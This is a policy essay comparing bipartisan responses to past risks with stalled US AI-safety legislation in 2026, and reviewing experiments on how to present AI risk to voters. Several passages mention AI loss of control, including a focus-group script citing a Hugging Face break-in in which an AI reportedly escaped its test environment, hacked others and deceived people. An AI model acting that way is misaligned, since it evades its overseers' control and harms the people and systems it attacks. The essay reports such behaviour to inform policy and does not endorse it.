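| AI, 2026 (contested) | Break-ins by AI agents, no mass harm | Partly, a few leading developers | None for a pause, not needed for audits | In general terms, with fights over details | AI developers | Criminals, China or the AI itself | None so far | Trump opposes binding rules | Rising from very low |

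### Explanations that fail on their own

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence against the idea that **visible harm** produces bipartisan agreement. Sunstein wrote in 2007 that a vivid incident, "a kind of September 11 for climate change," might be enough to change American attitudes and might even be necessary. The pandemic was far deadlier than September 11, yet members of Congress drew opposite lessons from it. Visible harm did help after the anthrax letters, which killed five people before the Senate passed Project BioShield by 99 to 0. But senators could respond to anthrax by filling a stockpile, which placed no noticeable burden on most people.

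A **chokepoint** explains the pattern better. A few companies made CFCs, every order for synthetic DNA goes through a supplier, and the Soviet warheads were at known sites. Mehta and Hopkins cite an evaluation of more than 200 other physical chokepoints against biological weapons, after which the evaluators still decided to put more effort into screening DNA orders. Climate change has no chokepoint. Flu viruses don't either, but Congress prepared for flu pandemics because the government can buy vaccine without controlling anybody. Only a handful of companies train the most advanced AI models, yet Congress has passed nothing. A chokepoint seems to matter mainly when the remedy is a restriction, because it determines how many people the restriction will inconvenience.

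Cheap substitutes are the standard explanation for the agreement on ozone. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* lists technically accessible substitutes, clear stakes and a limited number of stakeholders among the reasons the problem was relatively simple. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) adds that, because substitutes were available or likely, a phase-out was such a good bargain that rich countries could afford to pay poorer ones not to start making the chemicals.

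Substitutes were much less ready than this suggests. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) reports that DuPont spent about $70 million looking for them in the late 1970s and revived the program only in 1986. It then committed more than $30 million in 1988 and more than $45 million in 1989. In 1988 observers didn't expect commercial production of HFC-134a, a leading replacement refrigerant, before 1993. A year later DuPont was promising it by the end of 1990. The treaty brought about the substitute at least as much as the substitute made the treaty possible. In the other agreed cases nobody needed a substitute, because nobody had to give up anything. Perhaps the agreed cases have in common that people could keep what they valued, which for refrigerator owners was cold food and not a particular gas.

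**Industry support** coincided with agreement on DNA, on ozone after 1986 and on vaccines, whose makers Congress paid. AI has some industry support but no such agreement. *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company wanted testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation "gates" that models would have to pass before release. *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (CBS News, 2026) reports that a top executive also endorsed a plan for mandatory outside safety reviews. These proposals are more specific than a general plea for regulation, but the FRONTIER Act, which would require such reviews, still hasn't left committee.

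One reason may be that people don't trust AI companies. In a Quinnipiac poll cited by Newsweek, 74 percent of Americans said they didn't trust the companies' leaders. Few voters have any opinion of the people who run DNA suppliers.

The question of **who pays** applies both to people within a country and to countries. Sunstein focuses mostly on countries, and argues that a treaty has the best prospects when the countries causing a problem also have the most to lose from it. Ozone depletion met that test for the United States, which stood to gain even by acting alone, but climate change did not. In the projections Sunstein uses, 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.93 percent of its economic output and Africa 3.91 percent, compared with 0.45 percent for the United States and 0.22 percent for China, the two largest emitters. Similar estimates put the Kyoto Protocol's worldwide benefits at $96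 billion and its costs at $217 billion or more.

All these figures are old, and Sunstein warned that they rested on debatable assumptions. They help explain why no senator would defend Kyoto in 1997, but not why Republicans and Democrats later moved apart. DNA screening resembles ozone in that a senator can vote for it without trusting any other government to follow. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that Americans buy 30 to 40 percent of the world's synthetic DNA, and that an American rule could plausibly reduce the risk from roughly half of all orders, because foreign suppliers want American customers.

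Both parties could treat DNA, warheads and anthrax as matters of defense because they could blame a **foreign or criminal culprit**. But the ozone vote was 83 to 0 even though the only culprits were companies at home and abroad. Blaming China for COVID-19 probably widened the partisan gap. By 2023 most voters in both parties thought the virus had come from a laboratory, but this did little to restore agreement on preparedness.

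**Change demanded of ordinary citizens** fits the table best. Climate policy and the COVID-19 response asked people to change how they live, while the agreed remedies asked them only to switch spray cans. But Democrats and Republicans were already behaving differently from each other in the second half of March 2020, when the restrictions were only days old. And the Kigali Amendment on refrigerants asked almost nothing of households, yet 27 of the 48 Republican senators who voted in 2022 opposed it.

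Presidents have backed measures that won bipartisan agreement and measures that stayed contested, and the president's party matters. Reagan backed the ozone treaty and George W. Bush proposed BioShield, and both kept Democratic support. Clinton, Obama and Biden had much more trouble winning Republican support on climate. Trump and Biden both wanted Americans vaccinated against COVID-19, but Republicans still ended up less likely than Democrats to accept the vaccine. A Republican president's backing therefore helps, at least when his own voters don't have to do much.

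**Salience** explains the least by itself. The theory that Congress agrees on issues few people follow fits DNA screening but not ozone, which was a popular subject. It also doesn't fit climate change, at least in the mid-2000s. Sunstein cites a ranking from that time in which Americans put climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer, yet the gap between Republican and Democratic voters on climate was widening.

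The table leaves out scientific certainty, which many people credit for the ozone treaty. *Ozone and climate governance* (2018) calls the assumption that science drives policy problematic in theory and questionable on the evidence, and the timing of both cases supports that doubt. The Senate approved the ozone treaty a day before the expert panel blamed CFCs for ozone loss, and the parties divided over climate as the evidence for warming grew stronger.

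### The combination that survives

In all four agreed cases, three conditions held at once:

1. The cost fell on a few organizations or on the Treasury, and ordinary people kept what they valued.
2. The organizations that had to act accepted the job or profited from it.
3. The president either supported the remedy or stayed out of the way.

Climate policy failed the first two conditions, and when a Democratic president met the third, his support put Republicans off. The COVID-19 response failed the first condition badly, and many of the businesses that paid for it never accepted it. On the third condition, Trump both supported the response and contradicted his own health officials.

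Since the conditions tend to hold or fail together, the seven rows can't show which matters most. The Kigali vote helps separate them. It met the first two conditions as well as the ozone treaty had, but the request came from a Democratic president and concerned climate change, and most Republicans voted no. Even allowing for the general decline of cooperation in the Senate, party leadership can apparently divide members over a cheap remedy that industry is willing to accept.

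AI in 2026 looks like a harder version of the Kigali vote. Bills that require audits and incident reports would cost a few companies money and require nothing of citizens, and some of those companies say they would accept the requirements. But Trump called the danger a hoax, and the speaker of the House told the companies to regulate themselves. On this reading, the nearest obstacle was political leadership, which could change faster than any feature of the technology. Trump's accord on outside auditing, announced two weeks after the hoax post, suggests that it can. The dispute over preemption is a separate obstacle that a friendlier president wouldn't remove.

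### Where AI differs

The companies that would be easiest to regulate in AI are also the ones with the most to lose. CFCs weren't especially profitable for DuPont, which sold many other things, and a DNA supplier can add $15 to an order for screening. Advanced models are nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Because so few companies build these models, a rule would be easy to enforce, but those companies also have a lot at stake in its wording and the money to fight over it.

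These companies also know far more about their products than the government does. Falkner found a similar imbalance over ozone. The negotiating governments never seriously considered running their own research on substitutes, so the chemical industry shaped what officials believed was feasible. With AI, outside groups openly object to this imbalance. On September 16, 2026, ARI joined a coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies in a letter asking Senate leaders to have the government, "not AI companies," set the safety standards and to make audits mandatory and independent (ARI 2026). Few people minded that federal DNA rules grew out of a protocol the suppliers wrote for themselves, but an AI law that began as the companies' own protocol would probably lose some of its strongest supporters.

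*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews work that compares AI with nuclear weapons, and reports that traditional arms control inspections fit software badly, especially software with both civilian and military uses. Several of the researchers it covers conclude that governments would do better to control physical inputs such as computing hardware than to monitor what a model can do. Advanced chips are the closest thing AI has to enriched uranium. The FRONTIER Act borrows a little of this idea by using the amount of training computation to decide which models it covers.

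AI companies would have no cheap substitute for the models a pause kept them from building. DuPont could sell the same customers a different refrigerant, but a company that has to stop building more capable models can sell only the ones it already has, while any competitor outside the rule keeps developing better ones. The Sanders-Casar bill goes further than a pause because its ban on superintelligence would be permanent, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026).

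Testing requirements only partly avoid this problem. If a company has to hold back a model that fails an evaluation, the release is delayed for an unknown length of time, and neither the company nor Congress can predict how often models will fail. Lawmakers can estimate what DNA screening would cost per order, but nobody can estimate the cost of requiring AI models to pass a test before release until regulators have run such a requirement for a while.

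The harm from AI may also come from the product itself. A DNA supplier checks the order and the customer, and if both pass, the molecule won't do anything unexpected. Checking customers won't stop a model from acting against the wishes of the lawful company running it. CFCs are a partial precedent because they did their damage in ordinary use by innocent people, but scientists could measure the resulting chlorine monoxide in the Antarctic stratosphere. Nobody can measure as directly how close a model is to escaping control, so the debate still relies on forecasts.

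Both supporters and opponents of AI restrictions cite competition with China. *Both Parties Agree on AI, Just Not Why* (2026), from Penta Group, a consultancy that advises companies on AI strategy, notes that the wish to stay ahead of China has brought together senators as different as Maria Cantwell and Marsha Blackburn on a bill to promote AI innovation. Speaker Johnson used the same rivalry to argue against a moratorium. People who want restrictions use it too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, includes tighter limits on chip sales in his case for regulation, and most voters in both parties support controls on exporting AI to adversaries. In the DNA debate, fear of China is mostly an argument for screening.

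Sunstein's test of who causes a problem and who suffers from it is more encouraging for AI than for climate change. The United States and China lead in advanced AI, and an uncontrollable system would threaten both, so their governments would have reason to restrain themselves if they believed in the danger. But neither would gain as clearly from acting alone as the United States did from limiting its own CFCs, because a disaster could still start in the other country. Soviet officials in 1991 also asked for American help in getting rid of surplus warheads they no longer wanted, while no one in Washington expects a similar request from Beijing about its AI models.

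### Biological weapons and loss of control

Politicians and companies find it easier to support rules on AI's possible contribution to biological weapons than rules on loss of control, the danger that AI systems act in ways their operators can't stop. Leaders of the main AI companies and AI skeptics both support screening DNA. According to Reuters' *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026), OpenAI also backs three bipartisan bills on biological data and research that it expects to help keep AI from speeding up the threat of bioweapons and synthetic viruses.

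The clearest reason for the difference is that people can support DNA screening without making a prediction about AI, so skeptics could sign the June letter. The case for a law against loss of control depends on such a prediction, and experts make opposite predictions.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) measured how far apart AI optimists and pessimists are. They used several language models to extract conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on Lex Fridman's technology podcast. For each topic, they paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one from a different speaker and checked whether one person could consistently hold both. On existential risk, 82 percent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 percent on jobs and 26 percent on AI's effect on human relationships. The speakers rarely disagreed about current facts.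 On existential risk, they differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect.

Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree on what AI can do now. LeCun expects gradual progress, with defensive AI systems to match hostile ones. Yampolskiy thinks a single failure could be final, and that no one can keep software that rewrites itself free of errors forever. More evidence might settle part of their disagreement, but moral persuasion won't, since they both already want to avoid extinction.

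The study sampled guests of a popular podcast, who don't represent experts as a whole, let alone Congress. Human coders checked the language models' extractions for thirty speakers. The study's three topics don't include biological weapons, so it can't show that experts agree more about those. LeCun counts AI-made bioweapons among the overstated dangers, so the agreement covers only the remedy.

DNA screening also binds another industry, whereas a rule on loss of control would govern the AI companies' own research. Government has had agencies, budgets and committees for biological weapons since at least 2001, and officials there are used to thinking about terrorists. Loss of control has no established place in government, and the bills on it would put different departments in charge.

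Another popular explanation is that loss of control is too abstract to win bipartisan agreement. Penta Group argues that the parties converge on physical questions about AI, such as where to put data centers, and diverge on abstract ones, such as whom to trust. Its own figures barely support this. The partisan gap is 11 points on data center sites and on who is to blame for electricity costs, 12 on safety reviews before a model's release, 13 on trust in government to regulate, and 14 on fear of losing a job. These figures come from four different pollsters, so differences of one to three points mean very little.

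Loss of control also has some bipartisan support in Congress. A Democrat and a Republican wrote the AI Kill Switch Act (Roll Call, *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill*, 2026), and more than 80 percent of likely voters in each party liked the idea of an off switch. But the bill is still in committee, while the policy of screening DNA orders has already survived a change of president. The gap in agreement between the two risks is therefore mostly among leaders and experts.

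### Agreement and results

A bipartisan vote doesn't reduce any danger by itself. Ozone is the strongest example of agreement leading to results. Jehn (2026) reports that 197 countries adopted the Montreal Protocol and that it cut the substances it covers by almost 100 percent. Results were weaker in the other agreed cases. Congress supported pandemic preparedness for fifteen years, but the country still did badly when a pandemic came. Both parties favor DNA screening, yet by one expert estimate about a fifth of orders go unscreened.

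International agreement can lead to just as little action. Sunstein lists fifteen European Union countries, all of which had ratified the Kyoto Protocol. In 2003, five years before the deadline, only France, Sweden and the United Kingdom had emissions at or below their targets, though Germany and Greece were close. Several of the others had raised their emissions by more than the United States, which had refused to join.

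One party can also act alone. Democrats passed the largest climate spending law in American history without a Republican vote, and California adopted its AI safety law under one-party control. Action without bipartisan support is more vulnerable to reversal. The United States has now left the Paris climate agreement twice, and the second withdrawal took effect on January 27, 2026, according to Zaelke's *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*. Agreement between the parties probably matters more as protection against repeal than as evidence that a policy works.

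### Limits of the comparison

The table's seven rows are too few to decide among nine explanations. Even if each feature could only be present or absent, there would be 512 possible combinations, and the table contains seven at most, so some other set of conditions would fit it as well as the three above. Sunstein, comparing only the ozone and climate treaties, warned that he had "only two data points." The nuclear analogy has the same problem. The 2025 review cites an earlier paper by Zaidi and Dafoe on the difficulty of learning from a single case and on possible biases in the historical record.

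The rows also aren't independent, because the two on pandemics describe the same programs and many of the same people. A reader who thinks that Reagan led on ozone from the start, or that AI has already done visible harm, would fill in some of the cells differently.

Historians and political scientists pick these cases because they know how they turned out. Ozone and Nunn-Lugar are famous successes, and climate change is a famous failure. This selection leaves out risks that neither party took up, some of which may also have had a chokepoint, a willing industry and a neutral president. Jacobson and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem in their study of state AI laws, which covered only bills that passed.

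Industry support is the column most likely to mislead, because companies may back a rule once they expect one. DuPont dropped its search for CFC substitutes when regulation seemed unlikely and backed international limits once it seemed likely again. Seven DNA suppliers formed a consortium in 2006, three years before the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, partly to get sensible rules in place before anything bad happened. OpenAI asked for a federal law while senators were drafting one and states were passing their own. If this is the usual order of events, a company's endorsement is often a result of political agreement and weak evidence of what caused it. Industry support may still help the agreement last, since a firm that has invested in complying has a reason to resist repeal, as American refrigerant makers did in 2026.

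The table also treats each feature as a property of the risk itself. Jacobson and colleagues instead attribute the bipartisan votes for early AI laws to strategic choices by the bills' promoters, not to anything inherent in the technology. Strategic choices also explain the votes in at least one older case. Colleagues had been afraid to defend Nunn and Lugar's proposal, but in November 1991 the two changed what it would fund, and within two weeks it had 86 votes.

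## Which ways of presenting AI risk persuade both sides

Nunn and Lugar changed both what their proposal would fund and how they described it, so we can't tell from their success how much the description mattered. An experiment can isolate the effect of the message by changing it while keeping the policy the same. Several researchers have run such experiments on AI risk since 2024. Most recorded survey answers, some also offered participants a petition to sign, and none could observe a vote.

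### An argument that worked with four groups

Engagious, a firm that tests political messages, ran focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on July 28–29 and August 13 and 20, 2026. Participants in these "dial tests" turn a dial as they listen, which lets the researchers see which lines please or annoy them. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), one order of argument worked with men and women of both ideologies:

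1. Problems people already notice, such as lost jobs, data centers, harm to children and the loss of privacy.
2. The break-in at Hugging Face, as a real case of AI escaping its test environment, hacking others and deceiving people.
3. Future dangers, from people who use AI to cause a catastrophe or control others to AI that threatens humans by itself.
4. Six specific measures: Energy Department testing, incident reports, a kill switch, stronger export controls on chips, freedom for states to pass safety laws if Congress does nothing, and more say for citizens over data centers.

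The second step was new in August and replaced the July script's warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies. Liberals found those warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Most participants in August had never heard of the break-in, and many were horrified. Dangers that had sounded like conjecture in July now seemed plausible to them.

"AI is making people dumber" did badly with both sides because people who used AI didn't think it was making *them* dumber. "AI is dehumanizing" did much better, and slightly better with liberals than with conservatives. Conservatives accepted regulation grudgingly and preferred specific measures to "more regulation." Liberals liked the measures too, but some expected companies to ignore them or the government to enforce them badly. Neither side believed much of a rival script that promised miracles in health, food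 production and the economy.

Engagious doesn't name its client or give group sizes or scores. It calls the optimistic text the "opposition" script, which suggests a client on the safety side. Focus groups can suggest why a line fails, but they can't measure how many Americans would agree with it, because they have few participants and one confident speaker can influence the rest. Engagious also changed several lines between rounds and added an admission that the danger sounds like Hollywood, so the break-in may not explain all of the improvement.

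Even in July, participants supported the six measures whether or not they feared a future catastrophe. The vivid story made them more afraid, but they may not have needed it to support the measures. The script included a proposal to let states act if Congress did nothing, but it left out the hardest part of the dispute in Congress, which is whether to give up state laws in exchange for a federal one.

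### What larger experiments found

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, asked a similar question of more people. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans in October 2025. Each person saw four messages at a time, 15 times over, and each time chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked first and messages about children second. Messages about extinction ranked last overall, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

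Trippenbach and his co-authors explain the result with three ideas from psychology: people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay more attention to things they can connect with their own lives. Their survey didn't test any of these explanations. It also had no control group, so it ranks the messages but doesn't show that any of them changed people's minds. In their focus groups, people who worried about AI taking their job rarely saw this as a political issue. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

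Extinction also did badly in a British trial by Social Change Lab, which studies social movements. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a technology founder's essay on the forum LessWrong, reports that in March 2026 the group randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The scores are apparently relative, so 14 doesn't mean that 14 percent were willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. Social Change Lab's funding proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, also included plans for an American study, but the essay says that no representative experiment of this kind exists for the United States.

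These results are about the general public. The same essay credits ControlAI, a small campaign group, with using the argument about catastrophe to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures. Legislators hear the argument in person, often at length, and can act on it without having to organize other people.

Extinction messages change some beliefs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly Americans and some British. Participants read five headlines about AI's extinction risk, present harms or benefits, while a control group read none. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third.

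Hoes and Gilardi mainly tested whether talk of extinction makes people care less about present harms. In their second study, headlines about extinction lowered the rated impact of those harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a borderline significant result. The effect disappeared in the larger third study. Whatever they read, people rated present harms as more likely than extinction. Hoes and Gilardi balanced their samples by ideology but report the main results for everyone together, so they don't show whether the headlines affected left and right equally.

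Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, compared people by ideology. In late 2024 they surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy, and asked most of them to read a statement about AI, automation and jobs by an invented politician. The politician promised to protect workers in the pessimistic version, to promote the technology in the optimistic version, and to do both in the balanced version. Everyone could then choose among three petitions on Change.org, or none.

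| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Willing to sign a petition |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 45% |
| Pessimistic | 6.7 points higher | No clear change |
| Balanced | 4.0 points higher | 3.5 points lower |
| Optimistic | 2.6 points lower | 3.0 points lower |

The statements changed opinions in the expected directions, and the effects didn't differ significantly by political ideology. But no statement made people more willing to sign, and only about 3 percent of the sample actually signed on the website. When the researchers questioned 2,991 respondents again about two months later, the effects on policy views had vanished. Battiston and colleagues studied jobs, the theme Seismic's respondents liked best, so a persuasive theme evidently isn't enough to produce lasting demand for a law. However, a single statement is weak exposure compared with a real campaign, which would repeat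 it for months.

### Information, values and cultural outlook

Giving people balanced facts about a technology can increase disagreement. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested this in a 2009 paper in *Nature Nanotechnology*, using the example of nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms. Their sample was more than 1,800 Americans, most of whom knew little or nothing about the subject. They also measured each person's cultural outlook, meaning how much the person valued equality over hierarchy and the community over the individual.

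Among participants who received almost no information, people with opposite outlooks judged the risks and benefits much alike. Others read two short paragraphs, one about possible benefits and one about possible risks, and gave weight to different parts depending on their outlook. People who favored hierarchy and individualism became more likely to think the benefits were greater, while people who favored equality and community became more likely to think the risks were.

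Battiston and colleagues found that statements about AI brought opinions closer together, whereas this pattern would predict that public education divides voters who now give similar answers about AI's dangers. The pessimistic statement mostly moved people who had begun as optimists, and the optimistic one mostly moved pessimists. The two experiments don't quite conflict, because Battiston's statements argued for a position and most respondents already had some opinion of AI. Polarization increased in a few groups, including people over 65 and people who disliked technology.

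Two other studies give some reason for optimism. According to King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* (2026), either a human manager or an algorithm assigned tasks to more than 1,500 workers. Working for the algorithm barely changed their views on using AI in government, but factual information changed them. In a choice experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), left-leaning and right-leaning respondents differed only modestly over whether governments or companies should regulate AI. People who saw AI mainly as a risk put more weight on safety than others did.

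Campaigners who expect listeners to filter facts through their values can try moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy with values the audience already holds. The psychologist Matthew Feinberg and the sociologist Robb Willer reported in 2013 that a message describing pollution as contamination, which appealed to purity, largely closed the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes. In 2015 they found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading that gay couples were proud, patriotic Americans, and that liberals supported military spending more when the argument was about fairness.

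Reframing doesn't always work. In a 2016 study of American opinion on climate policy, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath replaced the usual argument about climate risk with arguments about jobs, health or stronger communities, and support barely changed. By then most Americans had heard about climate change for years and knew which party cared about it. AI is newer, so reframing might do more. But Koçak and colleagues found that experts who disagree about extinction mostly differ over forecasts. An appeal to patriotism or purity could make a safety law more attractive to conservatives without convincing anyone that a model might escape control.

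### Presenting AI as a national-security matter

Republican voters already like some of the measures this approach suggests, such as export controls on chips, and they may have heard the argument before. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the AI risks in news articles published between January 2022 and October 2024. The most prominent risk was misuse by malicious people in right-leaning American outlets, and social, economic and environmental harm in left-leaning ones.

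The drawback of appealing to fear of China is that the same fear is the main argument against restricting American companies. In Engagious's groups, some conservative men worried that nothing would bind China if the United States regulated itself. Most of those men still supported a binding international agreement, but Speaker Johnson cited rivalry with China in rejecting a moratorium.

The approach can also distort the risk by attributing it to enemies, when a company in California could lose control of its own system. Sophia Hatz's review of 43 works, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports that scholars mostly reject the term "arms race" for AI competition as a whole, because AI has uses across the economy and isn't a single weapon. In one model she describes, spending on safety can increase the danger because developers who feel safer release immature systems sooner.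 She also covers warnings that official secrecy damages deliberation and the trust that cooperation needs.

Supporters can reply that this approach has already produced results. It won money for securing warheads in 1991, and President Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary early access to advanced models was about cybersecurity.

### Attaching AI to biological weapons

The open letter of June 2026 on DNA screening attracted both AI executives and critics of AI hype, because signers didn't have to agree about AI. A biological weapon is also easier to picture than a loss of control. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports a test of several stories about AI. The most compelling was about an identifiable victim of a nerve agent designed by AI, although it was invented and the others came from news reports. (A nerve agent is a chemical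 weapon, but the lesson about having a victim probably carries over.)

Weapons of mass destruction were a middling theme in Seismic's test, appealing mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A bipartisan campaign may need these groups most, since Republican leaders have been the main obstacle to a law. But a campaign built on this theme alone would appeal less to young people and Democrats.

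This approach covers less of the risk than the other three. A law on DNA orders would do nothing about AI systems that hack or resist shutdown, yet AI companies could point to their support for it as evidence that they act responsibly. Members of Congress who had voted for it might feel that they had dealt with AI. The best defense of the approach is that the law would be worth having even if AI stopped improving, and that Congress is closer to passing it than to passing any bill on loss of control.

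### Comparing AI to nuclear weapons

Comparing an AI catastrophe to nuclear war can help campaigners who struggle to describe one, because Americans can already picture a nuclear war. Trippenbach and colleagues discuss the 1983 television film *The Day After*, which affected opinion on nuclear weapons although it showed a war that had never happened. They think it worked because viewers knew what had happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. But none of the experiments described here tested the comparison on Republicans and Democrats.

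Hatz collects criticisms of the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, while AI is useful in most industries. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they aren't radioactive. Anyone can copy a trained model once its developer releases it, but nuclear weapons and materials can't be copied that way. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear research from early on. When governments discussed nuclear controls after 1945, Hiroshima had given them a shared understanding of the danger, which they lack for AI. A listener who takes the comparison literally could conclude that the military should guard AI like a bomb, and overlook the danger from a product already on millions of computers.

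Hatz still defends the analogy, arguing that the differences between the two technologies can show which nuclear policies wouldn't work for AI. The Baruch Plan of 1946 would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international body, but the Soviet Union rejected it because it saw the plan as a way to preserve American dominance. Any AI treaty that locks in one country's lead would probably meet the same objection. She also points out that people took radical proposals seriously between 1944 and 1951, which makes ambitious ideas about AI easier to discuss. This is a good defense of using the analogy in research, but it does less to justify using it in a campaign, where voters hear it in a sentence or two without the list of differences.

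### Starting from present harms

Calls to hold AI companies accountable do well in message tests and appeal to people who seldom agree. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI safety, calling AI the only issue that has Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders fighting for the same thing. All four had endorsed a declaration with headings such as "Accountability for AI companies." In Britain, *UK Compass* found that a promise to rein in billionaire tech power was the only tested message that appealed to both the left-wing Greens and the right-wing Reform party.

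Attention to one harm can lead to a broader law. The LessWrong essay cites Molly Russell, a British girl whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her father's campaign began with Instagram and contributed to the Online Safety Act, which regulates platforms in general. The essay expresses the hope that laws on AI chatbots or hiring software will similarly create testing, incident reports and independent oversight that also help against catastrophe, but calls this the least proven part of its argument. The AI law that passed Congress most easily, the Take It Down Act of 2025, dealt with fake intimate images and led to nothing on catastrophic risk in the following 18 months.

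Present harms also carry party associations. Environmental harm, the theme that did best in Britain, is one of the most partisan subjects in the United States. Wording can add to the problem. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to stop describing harm as inevitable, which makes sense if fatalism discourages action. But it also recommends explaining how AI can reduce bias and "empower marginalized communities." Many Republicans would hear that as a Democratic cause, much as Idaho legislators resisted a bill about racial bias until its sponsor talked about secrecy.

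AI researchers on both sides of a long dispute object to mixing present and future harms. *Nature*'s editors wrote in 2023 that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, report that researchers who fear extinction compare working only on bias to rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. They argue that the two camps support many of the same rules, and that sorting everyone into camps makes conflict worse. Hoes and Gilardi's results weaken the charge that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. They don't address the opposite worry, that talk of chatbots and electricity bills distracts people from extinction.

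A campaigner who talks about jobs to win support for a law on loss of control could also be accused of dishonesty. Engagious's script largely avoids this problem because it openly raises the catastrophic risks after the present ones and lists the proposed measures.

### Once party leaders take sides

All these experiments took place before September 14, 2026, when President Trump posted that the idea of AI destroying humanity was a hoax. His post may have made their results out of date. In a 2003 study by the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen, students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party supported it. Liberal students backed harsh cuts they thought Democrats favored, and conservative students backed generous benefits they thought Republicans favored. Most said the policy's content had influenced them more than the party had.

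In their 2013 experiments on oil drilling and immigration, James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus found that people chose the stronger argument when the parties were not far apart. When people read that the parties were polarized, they followed their own party even if its argument was weaker, and they were more confident in their opinions. This suggests that careful wording matters most before party leaders divide.

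The best evidence on the other side is a larger 2023 experiment by Ben Tappin, Adam Berinsky and David Rand, with 4,531 Americans and 24 policy issues. Some participants read an argument and were also told that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite view. The leader's view often affected people more than the argument did, but it didn't make the argument less persuasive. Applied to AI, this would mean that Trump's post reduced Republican support for safety rules, but a good message could still win some of it back.

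In polls taken after the post, similar shares of both parties still wanted the government to make human control of AI a high priority, which suggests that Republican voters hadn't changed their minds about the basic goal. The post was more obviously useful to Republican members of Congress, who could cite it as a reason not to act, and a better slogan for voters would do little to change that.

The messenger may therefore matter more than the words. In a 2021 field experiment led by Matthew Goldberg at Yale, voters in two competitive congressional districts were shown a month of online advertisements in which Republicans and other conservatives talked about climate change. The advertisements raised Republican voters' understanding of climate change by several percentage points. Bristow and colleagues call people who hold an unexpected view for their side "surprising validators," and Bannon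 is an example on AI regulation. Altman and Amodei were not persuasive messengers for conservatives in the July focus groups.

### Whether seeking agreement weakens the policy

Critics of bipartisan campaigns can point out that the broadest coalitions form around the vaguest texts. Bannon and Sanders can both endorse "Keeping Humans In Charge" because the phrase leaves open who will enforce it. The Idaho bill lost its bias requirement before it passed, and the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Vague or weak agreement is a worse problem for AI than for many other risks, because a weak federal law could also displace stronger state laws.

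People who favor compromise can answer that a modest first step sometimes leads to a strong rule, as the Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut in CFCs did. Voters in both parties also seem willing to accept more than vague principles. In Engagious's groups, conservatives and liberals supported measures including a kill switch and federal testing, both of which would place real demands on AI companies. Proposals mostly weaken later, when members of Congress bargain with the president and one another.

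Much depends on whether a compromise can become stricter without another rare moment of agreement. The Montreal Protocol let its members tighten its limits as the evidence changed, and the Cotton-Klobuchar bill on DNA would require regular reviews of its rules. The preemption clause in the FRONTIER Act has no expiry date, so states could not fill the gap if Congress passed the bill and then neglected the issue.
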